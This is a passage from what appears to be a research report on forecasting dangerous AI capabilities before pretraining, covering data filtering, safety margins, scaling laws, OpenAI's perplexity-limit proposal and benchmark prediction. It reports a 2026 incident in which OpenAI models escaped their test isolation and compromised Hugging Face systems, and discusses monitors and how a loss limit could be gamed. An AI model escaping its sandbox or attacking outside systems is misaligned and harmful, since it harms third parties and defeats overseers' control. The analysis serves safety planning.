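Undoing a filter may cost little, however. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences. Larger models, up to 3 billion parameters, lost more ability, but fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored it for at most about $80 of computing time. They estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues had anticipated this objection and expect the text to be the main obstacle, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce. A published model's filter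 may therefore stop an amateur but probably not a group with its own experts. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, an attacker must first steal the parameters or get permission to fine-tune them.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make the filter harder to undo. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the filtered-out medical documents, to make the model worse at predicting them. A model with about 1 billion parameters trained this way needed 2.09 million tokens of medical fine-tuning to predict medical research text as well as an unfiltered model. That is about twenty times the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone, but only about 0.01% of the text used in pretraining. On medical test questions, the model trained this way still did worse than the filtered one after much longer medical fine-tuning.

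They also found that suppression could begin 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining. A late start made the knowledge harder to restore, but in their larger models it did more damage to other abilities. A developer could therefore test a partly trained model before deciding whether to suppress anything, if it had filtered the data and kept the removed documents.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, postpone the decision even further. They reserve a small set of parameters for a risky subject and let examples labelled with that subject change only those parameters. After training, the developer can set the reserved parameters to zero to delete most of the model's knowledge of the subject. In a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, this removed biology with less harm to other knowledge than filtering caused, and it resisted fine-tuning about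 as well. The method slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6%. The developer must still choose the subject before pretraining, but it can measure the model's abilities before deciding what to delete, and it could keep a full version for trusted users. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) has a similar aim.

Some developers filter for much simpler things. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual content from the pretraining data of Beam, a language model, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future training. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that frontier developers who mentioned filtering out harmful content did not say precisely what they had removed or how they had checked the result. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether a forecast had influenced what was removed.

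### Security before release

Protecting the parameters and isolating the training environment can take months, because the developer has to redesign networks, restrict staff access and set up monitoring. If the developer starts this work only after tests reveal a dangerous capability, the model will be poorly protected for much of that time.

Harm can also occur before release. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment during internal cybersecurity tests and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI kept for internal use, and the models were running with reduced safeguards.

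Developers reduce safeguards in such tests to see everything a model can do. The isolation must then work without refusal training or request filters, so the developer has to finish it before the tests begin. OpenAI has since tightened isolation and access to model parameters, and delayed some training runs while it did so.

### Calculating the safety margin

Suppose that a requirement, such as a strict data filter, applies to any model that will score above 60 on a 100-point test of a dangerous skill. The developer must decide before pretraining, and it forecasts a score of 45. Assume that forecast errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, centred on zero. Its standard deviation, σ, measures how widely the errors spread; about two-thirds of them are smaller than σ. The chance that the model will pass 60 is

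chance = 1 − Φ((60 − forecast) ÷ σ),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a certain point. With σ = 10, the threshold is 1.5 standard deviations above the forecast, and the chance is about 7%. With σ = 18, it is only 0.83 standard deviations above, and the chance is about 20%.

There are two ways for the developer to be wrong. A missed crossing is a model that passes 60 although the requirement was not applied. A false alarm is a model that stays below 60 although the requirement was applied. Suppose the developer accepts a chance of at most 1% that any given run will be a missed crossing. One per cent of a bell curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above its centre, so the requirement must apply from a forecast of

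60 − 2.33 × σ.

This gives a trigger of about 37 when σ is 10 and about 18 when σ is 18. The safety margin, the distance between the trigger and the threshold, is 23 points in the first case and 42 in the second.

| Forecast score | Chance of passing 60 if σ = 10 | Requirement applies? | Chance of passing 60 if σ = 18 | Requirement applies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Below 0.01% | No | 0.6% | No |
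| 25 | 0.02% | No | 3% | Yes |
| 35 | 0.6% | No | 8% | Yes |
| 45 | 7% | Yes | 20% | Yes |
| 55 | 31% | Yes | 39% | Yes |

If a developer planned one run at each of these forecasts, the requirement would apply to two of the five with the narrower error and to four with the wider one. On average, fewer than one of those four models would exceed 60. When σ reaches about 26, the trigger falls to zero and the requirement applies to every run, whatever its forecast. To keep the margin to 10 points, the developer would need a σ of about 4.3.

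These results assume that forecasts are not systematically too low. If they fall short by 5 points on average, the trigger must drop by another 5. The bell curve may also understate how often large errors occur, for example when a new training method produces a sudden jump in ability. Past forecasts are only a weak check on this. If errors big enough to cause a missed crossing occurred in one run out of 20 instead of one in 100, a developer with 12 past forecasts would have a 54% chance of never having seen one.

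### What each mistake costs

The limit of 1% implies a judgment about costs. If a missed crossing costs *M* and a false alarm costs *F*, applying the requirement is worthwhile when the chance of a crossing exceeds

*F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

A limit of 1% is right if a missed crossing is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. If it is nine times as bad, the limit becomes 10%, and the trigger forecasts rise to about 47 and 37.

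A false alarm that leads a developer to filter data unnecessarily wastes little computation, since the filter in *Deep Ignorance* used less than 1% of the training computation. The loss of useful text is a bigger problem. According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The other 56% could have taught the model legitimate biology. Stricter security costs money and slows researchers down. If the developer delays a run or trains a smaller model, it could lose most of what it hoped to gain from the project.

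If the forecast fails to predict that a model will cross a capability threshold, the developer might have to retrain the model or leave a dangerous one with weak protection. The developer of a closed model can still add request filters or postpone the release. A developer that has published a model's parameters can't recall the copies.

How accurate the forecast must be therefore depends on the measure. A developer that applies an inexpensive filter or a basic security rule to every frontier run can tolerate a very poor forecast. But if a σ of 18 meant that a rule delayed four out of five projects, most of them harmless, a company with competitors would probably abandon it. Forecasts need to be most accurate for measures that are both expensive and impossible to add later.

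Developers have accepted the risk of false alarms before. O'Brien and colleagues report that Anthropic activated stronger protections for its Claude Opus 4 model because it "could not rule out" that the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make weapons of mass destruction. Before pretraining, a developer has no model to test and can usually rule out even less.

### Scores, thresholds and unlisted hazards

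The calculation assumes that the danger begins at a score of exactly 60, but developers usually define their thresholds by what people could do with a model. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry report, gives the example of significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds to create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To check for this, assessors may test the model for specific skills that experts consider obstacles to an attack, or have novices attempt a simulated attack with and without the model. A benchmark score is only indirect evidence of this ability. On the original WMDP-Bio test, for example, O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%.

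Forecasting that a model will cross such a threshold is therefore also uncertain because the score that corresponds to the dangerous ability must itself be estimated. Suppose that experts put that score at 60, with a standard deviation of 10. If their error is independent of a forecast error of 10, the combined standard deviation is √(10² + 10²), or about 14, and the trigger falls from 37 to 27. If the forecast error is 18, the trigger falls from 18 to 12.

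Forecasting whether a model's score will cross a threshold is sometimes easier, though, than forecasting the score itself. If the forecast is 95 and the threshold is 60, an error of 20 points doesn't change the decision. A developer needs a more precise forecast only when the likely error is large enough to put the score on the other side of the threshold.

Neither calculation helps with a hazard that nobody has listed, because there is no test, threshold or forecast from which to measure a safety margin. A data filter doesn't help either, because someone has to specify what it removes. Shevlane and colleagues noted in 2023 that frontier models often show capabilities their developers did not foresee. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* raises as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from harmless data that a filter has approved.

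A developer can prepare for such surprises only with measures that don't depend on predicting a particular hazard. Isolation limits the damage a model can do to outside systems, even through abilities nobody predicted, and securing the parameters makes them harder to steal whatever the model has learned. Shevlane and colleagues recommend testing for extreme risks at regular intervals during training, and pausing the run if the results are worrying enough. Those tests are designed to detect known dangers, but they give researchers repeated chances to notice unexpected ones while they can still stop the run.

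## How well can pretraining loss be predicted, and does it reveal which abilities will appear?

Pretraining loss is probably the easiest thing to forecast about a planned model. It is the average error in predicting the next token of text the model has not seen, and it falls smoothly as developers use larger models, more data and more computation. A developer can train several small models, fit a curve called a scaling law to their losses, and extend it to the planned model. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that AI companies use loss to set common limits on development. But a hazard analysis depends on what a model will be able to do, and no formula yet predicts which abilities a model will have from its loss.

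### What the loss measures

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates the loss calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gives "chocolate" a probability of 50%, its error on that token is the negative natural logarithm of 0.5, or 0.69. The error is 2.30 at 10% and 0.01 at 99%. The average of these errors over a long text is the loss, which researchers also call cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 7 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

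Even a perfect predictor would have some loss on ordinary text, because most sentences could continue in several ways. This remaining loss is called the entropy of the text.

### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wanted to know how a developer with a fixed computing budget should divide it between a larger model and more data. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted this formula to the results:

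L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the estimated entropy of the text. The middle term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the last term is the extra loss from limited data. Doubling the parameters reduces the middle term by about 21%, and doubling the data reduces the last term by about 18%.

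The formula takes its name from Chinchilla, a model that the team trained afterward with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. For those values it gives

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the computation is roughly 6 × N × D, or 5.9 × 10²³ operations for Chinchilla. If a developer has ten times as much and splits the increase evenly, N and D each grow by a factor of √10, or about 3.16. The formula then gives

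L = 1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118 ≈ 1.86.

The same calculation for other budgets gives these values:

| Computation relative to Chinchilla | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | 700 million | 14 billion | 2.68 |
| 1/100 | 7 billion | 140 billion | 2.18 |
| 1 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 |
| 10 | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 |
| 100 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 |

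At Chinchilla's scale and above, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining distance between the loss and 1.69. These reductions become small, so a forecast error of 0.05 can be as large as the whole effect of using ten times as much compute.

Total compute affects loss much more than how a developer splits it between model size and training data. At roughly Chinchilla's compute budget, the formula's optimum is a model of about 40 billion parameters trained on more data, but its predicted loss is only about 0.005 lower than Chinchilla's.

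### Why a good fit can give a bad forecast

Scaling laws have misled developers before. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that a 2020 scaling law relied on the early stages of many training runs instead of finished ones, which made large models trained on little data look better than they were. GPT-3 and Gopher, two large models of that period, were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter, while Chinchilla was trained on 20.

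*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed data from the original Chinchilla experiments and found that the published formula did not fit them adequately. Refitting the formula gave substantially different numbers. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the advice to increase parameters and data at the same rate has held up better. That advice depends mainly on the two exponents being close to each other, whereas a loss forecast depends on all five fitted numbers.

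*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tests how well the formula forecasts. When fitted to all the original runs that compared models at fixed computing budgets, the formula matched them well, including the most expensive ones. The paper then fits the formula only to cheaper runs and uses it to predict the expensive ones, with a 50-fold gap between the largest budgets in the two groups. These predictions were poor and got worse as the gap grew.

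Another comparison, *Skaling* (2026), found a similar pattern in a different set of runs. The Chinchilla formula explained 99.5% of the variation in loss, but its error far outside the fitted range was about three times its error inside it. A new formula reduced the error far outside that range by more than 80% when fitted to a restricted selection of the runs, but by only about 6% when fitted to the full set.

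Extrapolation is difficult partly because several formulas can fit the same small runs about equally well but give different predictions for larger ones. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) discusses it for scaling laws. A developer that plans to extend a curve a long way should therefore hold back the largest of its small runs, predict them from the others, and use the errors to estimate σ, the spread of forecast errors that determines the safety margin. This estimate may still be too low, because the planned model is further from the fitted runs than any run in the test.

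Changing the training data also changes the law. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted a formula of the same form to results on C4, a large collection of web pages. Its constant is about 1.87 instead of 1.69, and it predicts a loss of about 2.02 instead of 1.94 for a model with Chinchilla's size and data. For a computing budget slightly smaller than Chinchilla's, the original team's estimates of the best model size ranged from 40 billion parameters on one dataset to 73 billion on C4, although part of that difference arose because they used two fitting methods.

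A new architecture can have a similar effect. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studied models that refine many tokens together instead of writing them one after another. As with Chinchilla, it was best to increase parameters and data at about the same rate. However, the best models were trained on 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as Chinchilla's rule prescribes and were correspondingly smaller. A developer that switched to this architecture would have to rerun its small experiments before it could forecast loss.

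Optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training, can also improve between the small runs and the large one. If a new optimiser lowers the loss as much as ten times the computation would, the run in the Chinchilla example ends at 1.86 instead of 1.94. Developers account for such gains by estimating effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for algorithmic improvements. Because developers adopt methods that work better, a forecast that ignores these gains will usually underestimate the model and can therefore miss a threshold crossing.

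### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

The best-known successful forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The company fitted a curve of the form

L = a × C^b + c,

where C is the training computation, b is negative and c is the loss that no amount of computation can remove. It used smaller models, trained by the same method with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's computation. The test text was OpenAI's own code, which it had kept out of the training data. The curve predicted GPT-4's final loss closely. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run had started, but used no results from the run, so it could have made the same forecast before pretraining.

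This gap is 200 times as large as the 50-fold gap at which the Chinchilla formula failed. But OpenAI had the advantage of designing its small runs as scaled-down versions of the large one, while the Chinchilla runs varied model size and data separately for another purpose. GPT-4 is also only one case, and a company has more reason to publish a forecast that succeeded than one that failed. The GPT-4 result still shows that a developer can sometimes predict the loss of a very large run accurately in advance if it keeps the method fixed.

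### Losses and abilities at OpenAI

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It charts the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models from GPT-3.5 onward, figures AI companies normally keep secret. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI measured every model on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it had kept out of training. The losses are well below Chinchilla's constant of 1.69, which was estimated for a different kind of text.

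Pachocki links several of the losses to abilities. The second column below shows each loss as the average probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct next token.

| Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | Model | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 | Productive step-by-step reasoning in writing |
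| About 0.76 | 47% | A later, unnamed model | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Future models | Unknown |

Pachocki stresses that it was not clear beforehand that the abilities in the last column would appear at the losses in the first. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year, but it did not know that the model with a loss of 0.76 could solve some of them until solutions began to arrive. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and concedes that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

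This is a forecast that something important will happen, but it lacks the information a team doing a hazard analysis would need to write a requirement. A team that knew in advance that its model would reach 0.76 could not have told from that number whether to prepare for better mathematics, better hacking or both.

The chart also shows how much can change while the loss stays nearly the same. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, points out that the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, although almost three years separate them. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, apart from GPT-4.5, which was larger. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less pretraining computation than GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5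 disappointed many people when it came out, despite its better base model.

Raschka is more impressed by how well log-perplexity has matched the models' apparent performance in practice. Mowshowitz agrees that the two are correlated but asks how much of the correlation is causal, since nearly everything about AI models improves over time. Pachocki's account of the mathematics results doesn't separate the effect of a better base model from that of its post-training. The chart also plots loss against dates, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against training compute. Without the compute figures, outsiders can't fit a scaling law to the series or check how well OpenAI could have predicted each value.

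### The proposal for common limits

Pachocki wants AI companies to agree on a first limit, measured by perplexity and other indicators, and not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. After reaching the milestone, companies would set the next limit. He gave no value for the first limit and no date, as PYMNTS notes.

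His first reason for using loss as the yardstick is that benchmarks soon become outdated. By the time of GPT-4, models had largely saturated the tests that researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, while teams have tracked perplexity throughout. He also expects AI to speed up pretraining research, possibly producing many advances in a short time as soon as 2027, and doubts that work on alignment and monitoring will keep pace. A limit on computation alone would not account for such advances, because they produce a better model from the same computation. According to Mowshowitz, an employee of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, prefers perplexity to computation for this reason but is not sure that it is the right metric. The employee posts as Tenobrus and was speaking personally.

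In *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement dated 30 November, OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and says that, used alongside other evaluations, it is the most promising basis for shared capability thresholds. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) attributes the statement to chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman. They want the conditions for passing the first threshold to concern monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. They add that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September without knowing whether other companies were following comparable standards, and that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

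Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, soon reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for the company's own MAI-2 Base model, which he placed close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had let Microsoft use its test set, and the two companies use the same tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Suleyman considers this access a special case and expects companies to need other tests and another unit for future comparisons.

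Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for limits of this kind. Mowshowitz also supports publication and has urged Anthropic and Google to follow. He thinks companies' numbers don't need to be comparable at first, because the most useful information is how each company's models change from one to the next. That would be enough to notice an acceleration, but a common limit requires numbers that are comparable across companies.

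### Problems with the measure

A model's loss per token depends on its tokeniser. In an invented example, two models predict the same 1,000-byte file equally well, each with a total error of 200 nats. One model's tokeniser cuts the file into 250 tokens, giving a loss of 0.80 per token. The other's cuts it into 200, giving a loss of 1.00. This difference, due only to the tokenisers, is larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Suleyman's suggested unit, bits per byte, removes it by converting the total error to bits and dividing by the file's length in bytes. Both models then score about 0.29.

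Measuring loss in bits per byte would not solve the problem that companies train on different data. A model trained heavily on code will predict OpenAI's code better than one trained mostly on medicine or literature, whatever the two models can do in other fields. Pachocki acknowledges that code is a poor test of the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what OpenAI trained them on. A common limit would need a test set that covers many fields and that no company has trained on. Sharing the set would make it harder to keep out of training data.

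Even OpenAI's own series may contain measurement artefacts. OpenAI introduced a tokeniser with a larger vocabulary with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for it. A larger vocabulary tends to produce fewer tokens, which would raise the loss per token and make later models look worse than they are. This could explain part of the flat stretch after GPT-4. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible because there is little held-out text.

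No one knows how low the loss on this test can go, either, and the importance of a further improvement depends on that floor. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove a sixth of the remaining error (the loss above the floor) if the floor were 0.40, but more than a third if it were 0.60. At the rate in the Chinchilla example, where ten times the computation removes about 30% of the remaining error, that fall would take about 3 times as much computation in the first case and more than 20 times in the second. Pachocki expects that near the floor, smaller reductions in loss will bring larger gains in intelligence. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argues more broadly that no common scale of AI capability, including log-loss, has units that represent equal gains in ability.

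Perplexity also doesn't measure the gains from chain-of-thought reasoning, which Pachocki says has drastically increased what models can do. It leaves out much of what reinforcement learning and tools add as well. Two companies with identical base models could therefore report the same perplexity even if only one of them had built a capable hacking agent.

O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, supports making further training depend on demonstrated control but objects to using perplexity as the measure. He would test whether models complete tasks, respect limits on their access and behave safely in isolated environments, because predicting text well doesn't show what an agent will do with access to other software. These tests measure the hazards more directly, but they require a working model, so they come too late for requirements that must be set before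 pretraining.

### The forecast behind a loss limit

A developer can measure loss throughout pretraining with little compute and stop the run when it reaches the limit. A poor forecast would then cost money but would not by itself carry the model past the limit. The developer could protect its investment by leaving a margin between the forecast loss and the limit. If the limit were 0.70 and the forecast error σ were 0.02, a developer that accepted a 1% chance of having to stop early would choose only runs with a forecast loss of about 0.75 or higher. With a σ of 0.03, the minimum would be about 0.77, which would rule out even a repeat of the model at 0.76.

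Somebody still has to choose the limit. An engineer can calculate a tank's maximum pressure from the strength of its steel, but no comparable calculation connects a loss of 0.70 with an ability to break into computer networks. Choosing 0.70 rather than 0.74 or 0.60 means judging that existing safeguards are good enough for models with a loss above 0.70 but perhaps not for models below it. That judgment is a capability forecast, though the precise number makes this easy to miss.

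Pachocki's proposal depends on only a weak version of such a forecast. The reasoning is that OpenAI has found important new abilities as loss fell, so companies should expect more as it falls further and improve their monitoring first. This is a reasonable argument for caution, and unlike a threshold for a named ability, it covers hazards that nobody has listed. But it can't show that models with a loss above the limit are safe. With enough reinforcement learning and good tools, a model with a loss of 0.80 might comply with the rule and still cross a dangerous capability threshold.

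A binding limit would also change developers' incentives. Perplexity has been a dependable measure while teams have been trying to lower it. Under a limit, a company might prefer a higher score, and could get one by leaving text that resembles the test out of pretraining and teaching the model that material later. Outside inspectors would therefore have to examine the training data and post-training as well as the score.

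The proposal would therefore have to rely heavily on its "other measurements". Better monitoring may catch an agent that misbehaves inside the company, but it would do little against a thief who runs a stolen copy without the monitor. A developer that plans to stop at 0.72 also could not tell from this number how reliable its request filter must be.

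## Can benchmark scores be predicted from smaller models?

Researchers can forecast some benchmark scores quite accurately. In the best cases, they have come within 2 percentage points using small models that together used about 1% of the large models' computation. Forecasts most often fail when the small models score no better than chance, because there is no trend to extend. Teams worried about a dangerous ability often face this problem, since they want to know about it before any model has it.

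### From compute to loss to accuracy

Researchers call a benchmark or other scored task a downstream task, to distinguish it from next-token prediction. The usual way to forecast a score takes two steps, which Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, set out for multiple-choice tests. They begin by predicting the "task loss", which measures how poorly a model predicts the correct answers to the test questions. The formula has the same form as the Chinchilla law for pretraining loss. They then convert the task loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve, which can be written as

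accuracy = b + a ÷ (1 + e^(k × (L − L₀))).

L is the task loss, b is the score from guessing, and a is the difference between b and the best possible score. L₀ is the loss at the middle of the curve, and k determines how steep the curve is. A model with a high loss scores about as well as guessing, a model with a very low loss gets almost everything right, and accuracy climbs quickly in between.

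Because of this shape, the size of the final error depends on where the model falls on the curve. For example, suppose a test has four possible answers per question, so that b is 25% and a is 75%, and that k is 10 and L₀ is 0.80. Suppose also that the developer's forecast of the task loss is always 0.10 too high.

| Forecast loss | Actual loss | Forecast accuracy | Actual accuracy | Error in points |
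|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30 | 1.20 | 25.5% | 26.3% | 0.8 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 45.2% | 62.5% | 17.3 |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 98.7% | 99.5% | 0.8 |

An error in loss that hardly matters at either end of the curve hides a large gain in ability in the middle. That is also where a safety team most needs a good forecast, because the model is just acquiring the skill.

Bhagia and colleagues' results show this uneven effect. For a 7-billion-parameter model, a 7.0% error in the loss on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, led to a 16.9% error in accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, a larger loss error of 11.7% led to an accuracy error of only 4.2%.

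### Forecasts that came close

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) recounts that, besides forecasting GPT-4's loss, OpenAI extrapolated its performance on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models trained with about a thousandth of the computation. OpenAI averaged the logarithm of the pass rate, which changes as much when a model goes from solving a problem once in 1,000 attempts to once in 100 as when it goes from once in 10 to every time. This shows progress in small models that the ordinary pass rate would hide. The average followed a predictable trend, but on some individual problems larger models did worse than smaller ones.

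Meta used the two-step method to forecast Llama 3's accuracy on ARC-Challenge. Bhagia and colleagues note that earlier such forecasts covered either one task or an average over many, and needed small runs that used at least 5% of the target model's computation.

Their own "model ladder" used less computation and made a separate forecast for each of eight tasks. They trained 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each on one to ten times the amount of data recommended under the Chinchilla rule. They then used these models to predict the scores of the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models in the open OLMo 2 family. The largest run in the ladder used roughly 1/80 of the computation of the 7-billion model and 1/200 of that of the 13-billion model. The forecasts were within 2 points on four tasks, including MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. The average error across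 all eight tasks was about 4 points. The largest errors were on the two ARC tests, where the forecasts were too low.

Part of this success came from how Bhagia and colleagues posed the questions. They checked which answer the model gave the highest probability, instead of showing it a list of lettered options. This gives a usable signal even from very small models, whereas models can't handle the lettered format until they have several billion parameters.

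They also found that forecasts tended to be worse for tests on which the loss of their largest small model fluctuated more from one saved version to the next near the end of training. The correlation between this fluctuation and the eventual error in predicted accuracy was 0.82. The finding rests on about ten tasks, but a developer could run the same check to see which forecasts to distrust before paying for the large run.

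Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, leave out the loss and predict accuracy directly from training compute:

−ln(accuracy) = A ÷ C^α.

C is the compute, and A and α are fitted separately for each benchmark. If a model scores 50% and each tenfold increase in compute halves the left-hand side, the first increase raises accuracy to 71% and the second to 84%. Scores on multiple-choice tests are first adjusted for guessing.

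Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the formula to the runs that used less compute, and used it to predict benchmark scores for runs with up to 6.7 times as much. The average error was 1.5 points, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-step method. The two-step versions often fitted the smaller runs better but predicted the larger ones less accurately. The researchers conclude that errors in the loss forecast grow when loss is converted to accuracy.

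Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite. When they predicted accuracy directly from model size and data, the average error exceeded 30 points. The two experiments differ too much to show which method is better. Krajewski and colleagues used another formula, kept the ratio of data to parameters fixed for this comparison and extrapolated a much shorter distance. They also fitted the formula only to runs at least 5 points above chance, where a trend was already visible.

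A developer can also make predictions from existing public models instead of training new small ones. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) used about 100 such models. Their scores on many benchmarks vary along a few underlying dimensions of capability, and model families differ mainly in how efficiently they turn compute into these capabilities. Ruan accurately predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks in several steps with tools, from its scores on simpler tests. A planned model has no such scores yet, so its developer would have to forecast them too, along with the efficiency of any new training method.

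### Tests that do not scale smoothly

Average scores across many tasks are easier to predict than scores on single tasks. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding by Gadre and colleagues that trends are clearer when researchers combine dozens of benchmarks. Much of this is because independent errors partly cancel when averaged. If forecasts for 25 tasks each have a typical independent error of 10 points, the typical error of their average is 10 ÷ √25, or 2 points. This helps a hazard analysis little, because it needs a forecast for a particular ability. A model's average score could match the forecast exactly while its hacking score was 20 points above its forecast.

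In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined each of the 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had studied. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably, as the scaling laws assume. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, fluctuated heavily, showed no trend or jumped suddenly.

The 39% counts only tasks whose accuracy followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so it isn't a limit on what other methods could forecast. Lourie and colleagues classed S-shaped jumps, for example, as irregular. Some of the irregularity also comes from the experiments. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one collection of models because their losses were too similar, but showed one in another collection with a wider range. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one set-up and scaled cleanly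 in the other, where details of the test, such as the number of answer choices, were different. Lourie and colleagues accept that better techniques may overcome these problems, and for now advise researchers to verify the trend in their own setting.

The choice of data matters as well. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of text and found that either could look better for the same task, depending on which text they used to measure the loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) partly explains this by citing evidence that loss corresponds closely to capability across changes in scale, architecture and even tokeniser, provided the pretraining data stay the same. Krajewski and colleagues changed the data by training models only on the web pages in C4, and those models scored at chance on mathematics and code. A developer that adds a large amount of code to its data after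 the small runs can therefore expect its coding forecast to be too low.

Larger models sometimes do worse than smaller ones on a task, which researchers call inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, 2023) describes 11 datasets with this property, collected through a public contest. It suggests four causes, one of which is that larger models are more likely to repeat memorised text than to follow an instruction to change it. But *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that performance on six of the 11 tasks recovered in sufficiently large models. If one of those six tasks had measured a dangerous capability, a developer that extended the downward trend would have wrongly concluded that the hazard was shrinking.

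Reversals also occur inside ordinary benchmarks. According to *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), larger models did consistently worse than smaller ones on 3.9% to 11.3% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. Some reversals will occur by chance among hundreds of problems, but these recurred in several model families. They barely affect a total score, but they matter more if those problems require an ability similar to the one the safety team is worried about.

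### The dispute over sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave sudden improvements their usual name, "emergent abilities". It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it but larger models have it, and concludes that extrapolating smaller models' performance is not enough to predict such abilities. Multi-step reasoning is a standard example.

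In 2023, Schaeffer and others replied that the jumps might be an artifact of scoring methods such as exact match, which gives no credit for an answer that is almost right (as recounted in *Agentic Large Language Models*). The same models improve smoothly under a continuous measure, such as the probability they assign to each correct token.

For example, suppose an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others. Its chance of getting the whole answer right is that probability raised to the tenth power.

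| Chance of getting one token right | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
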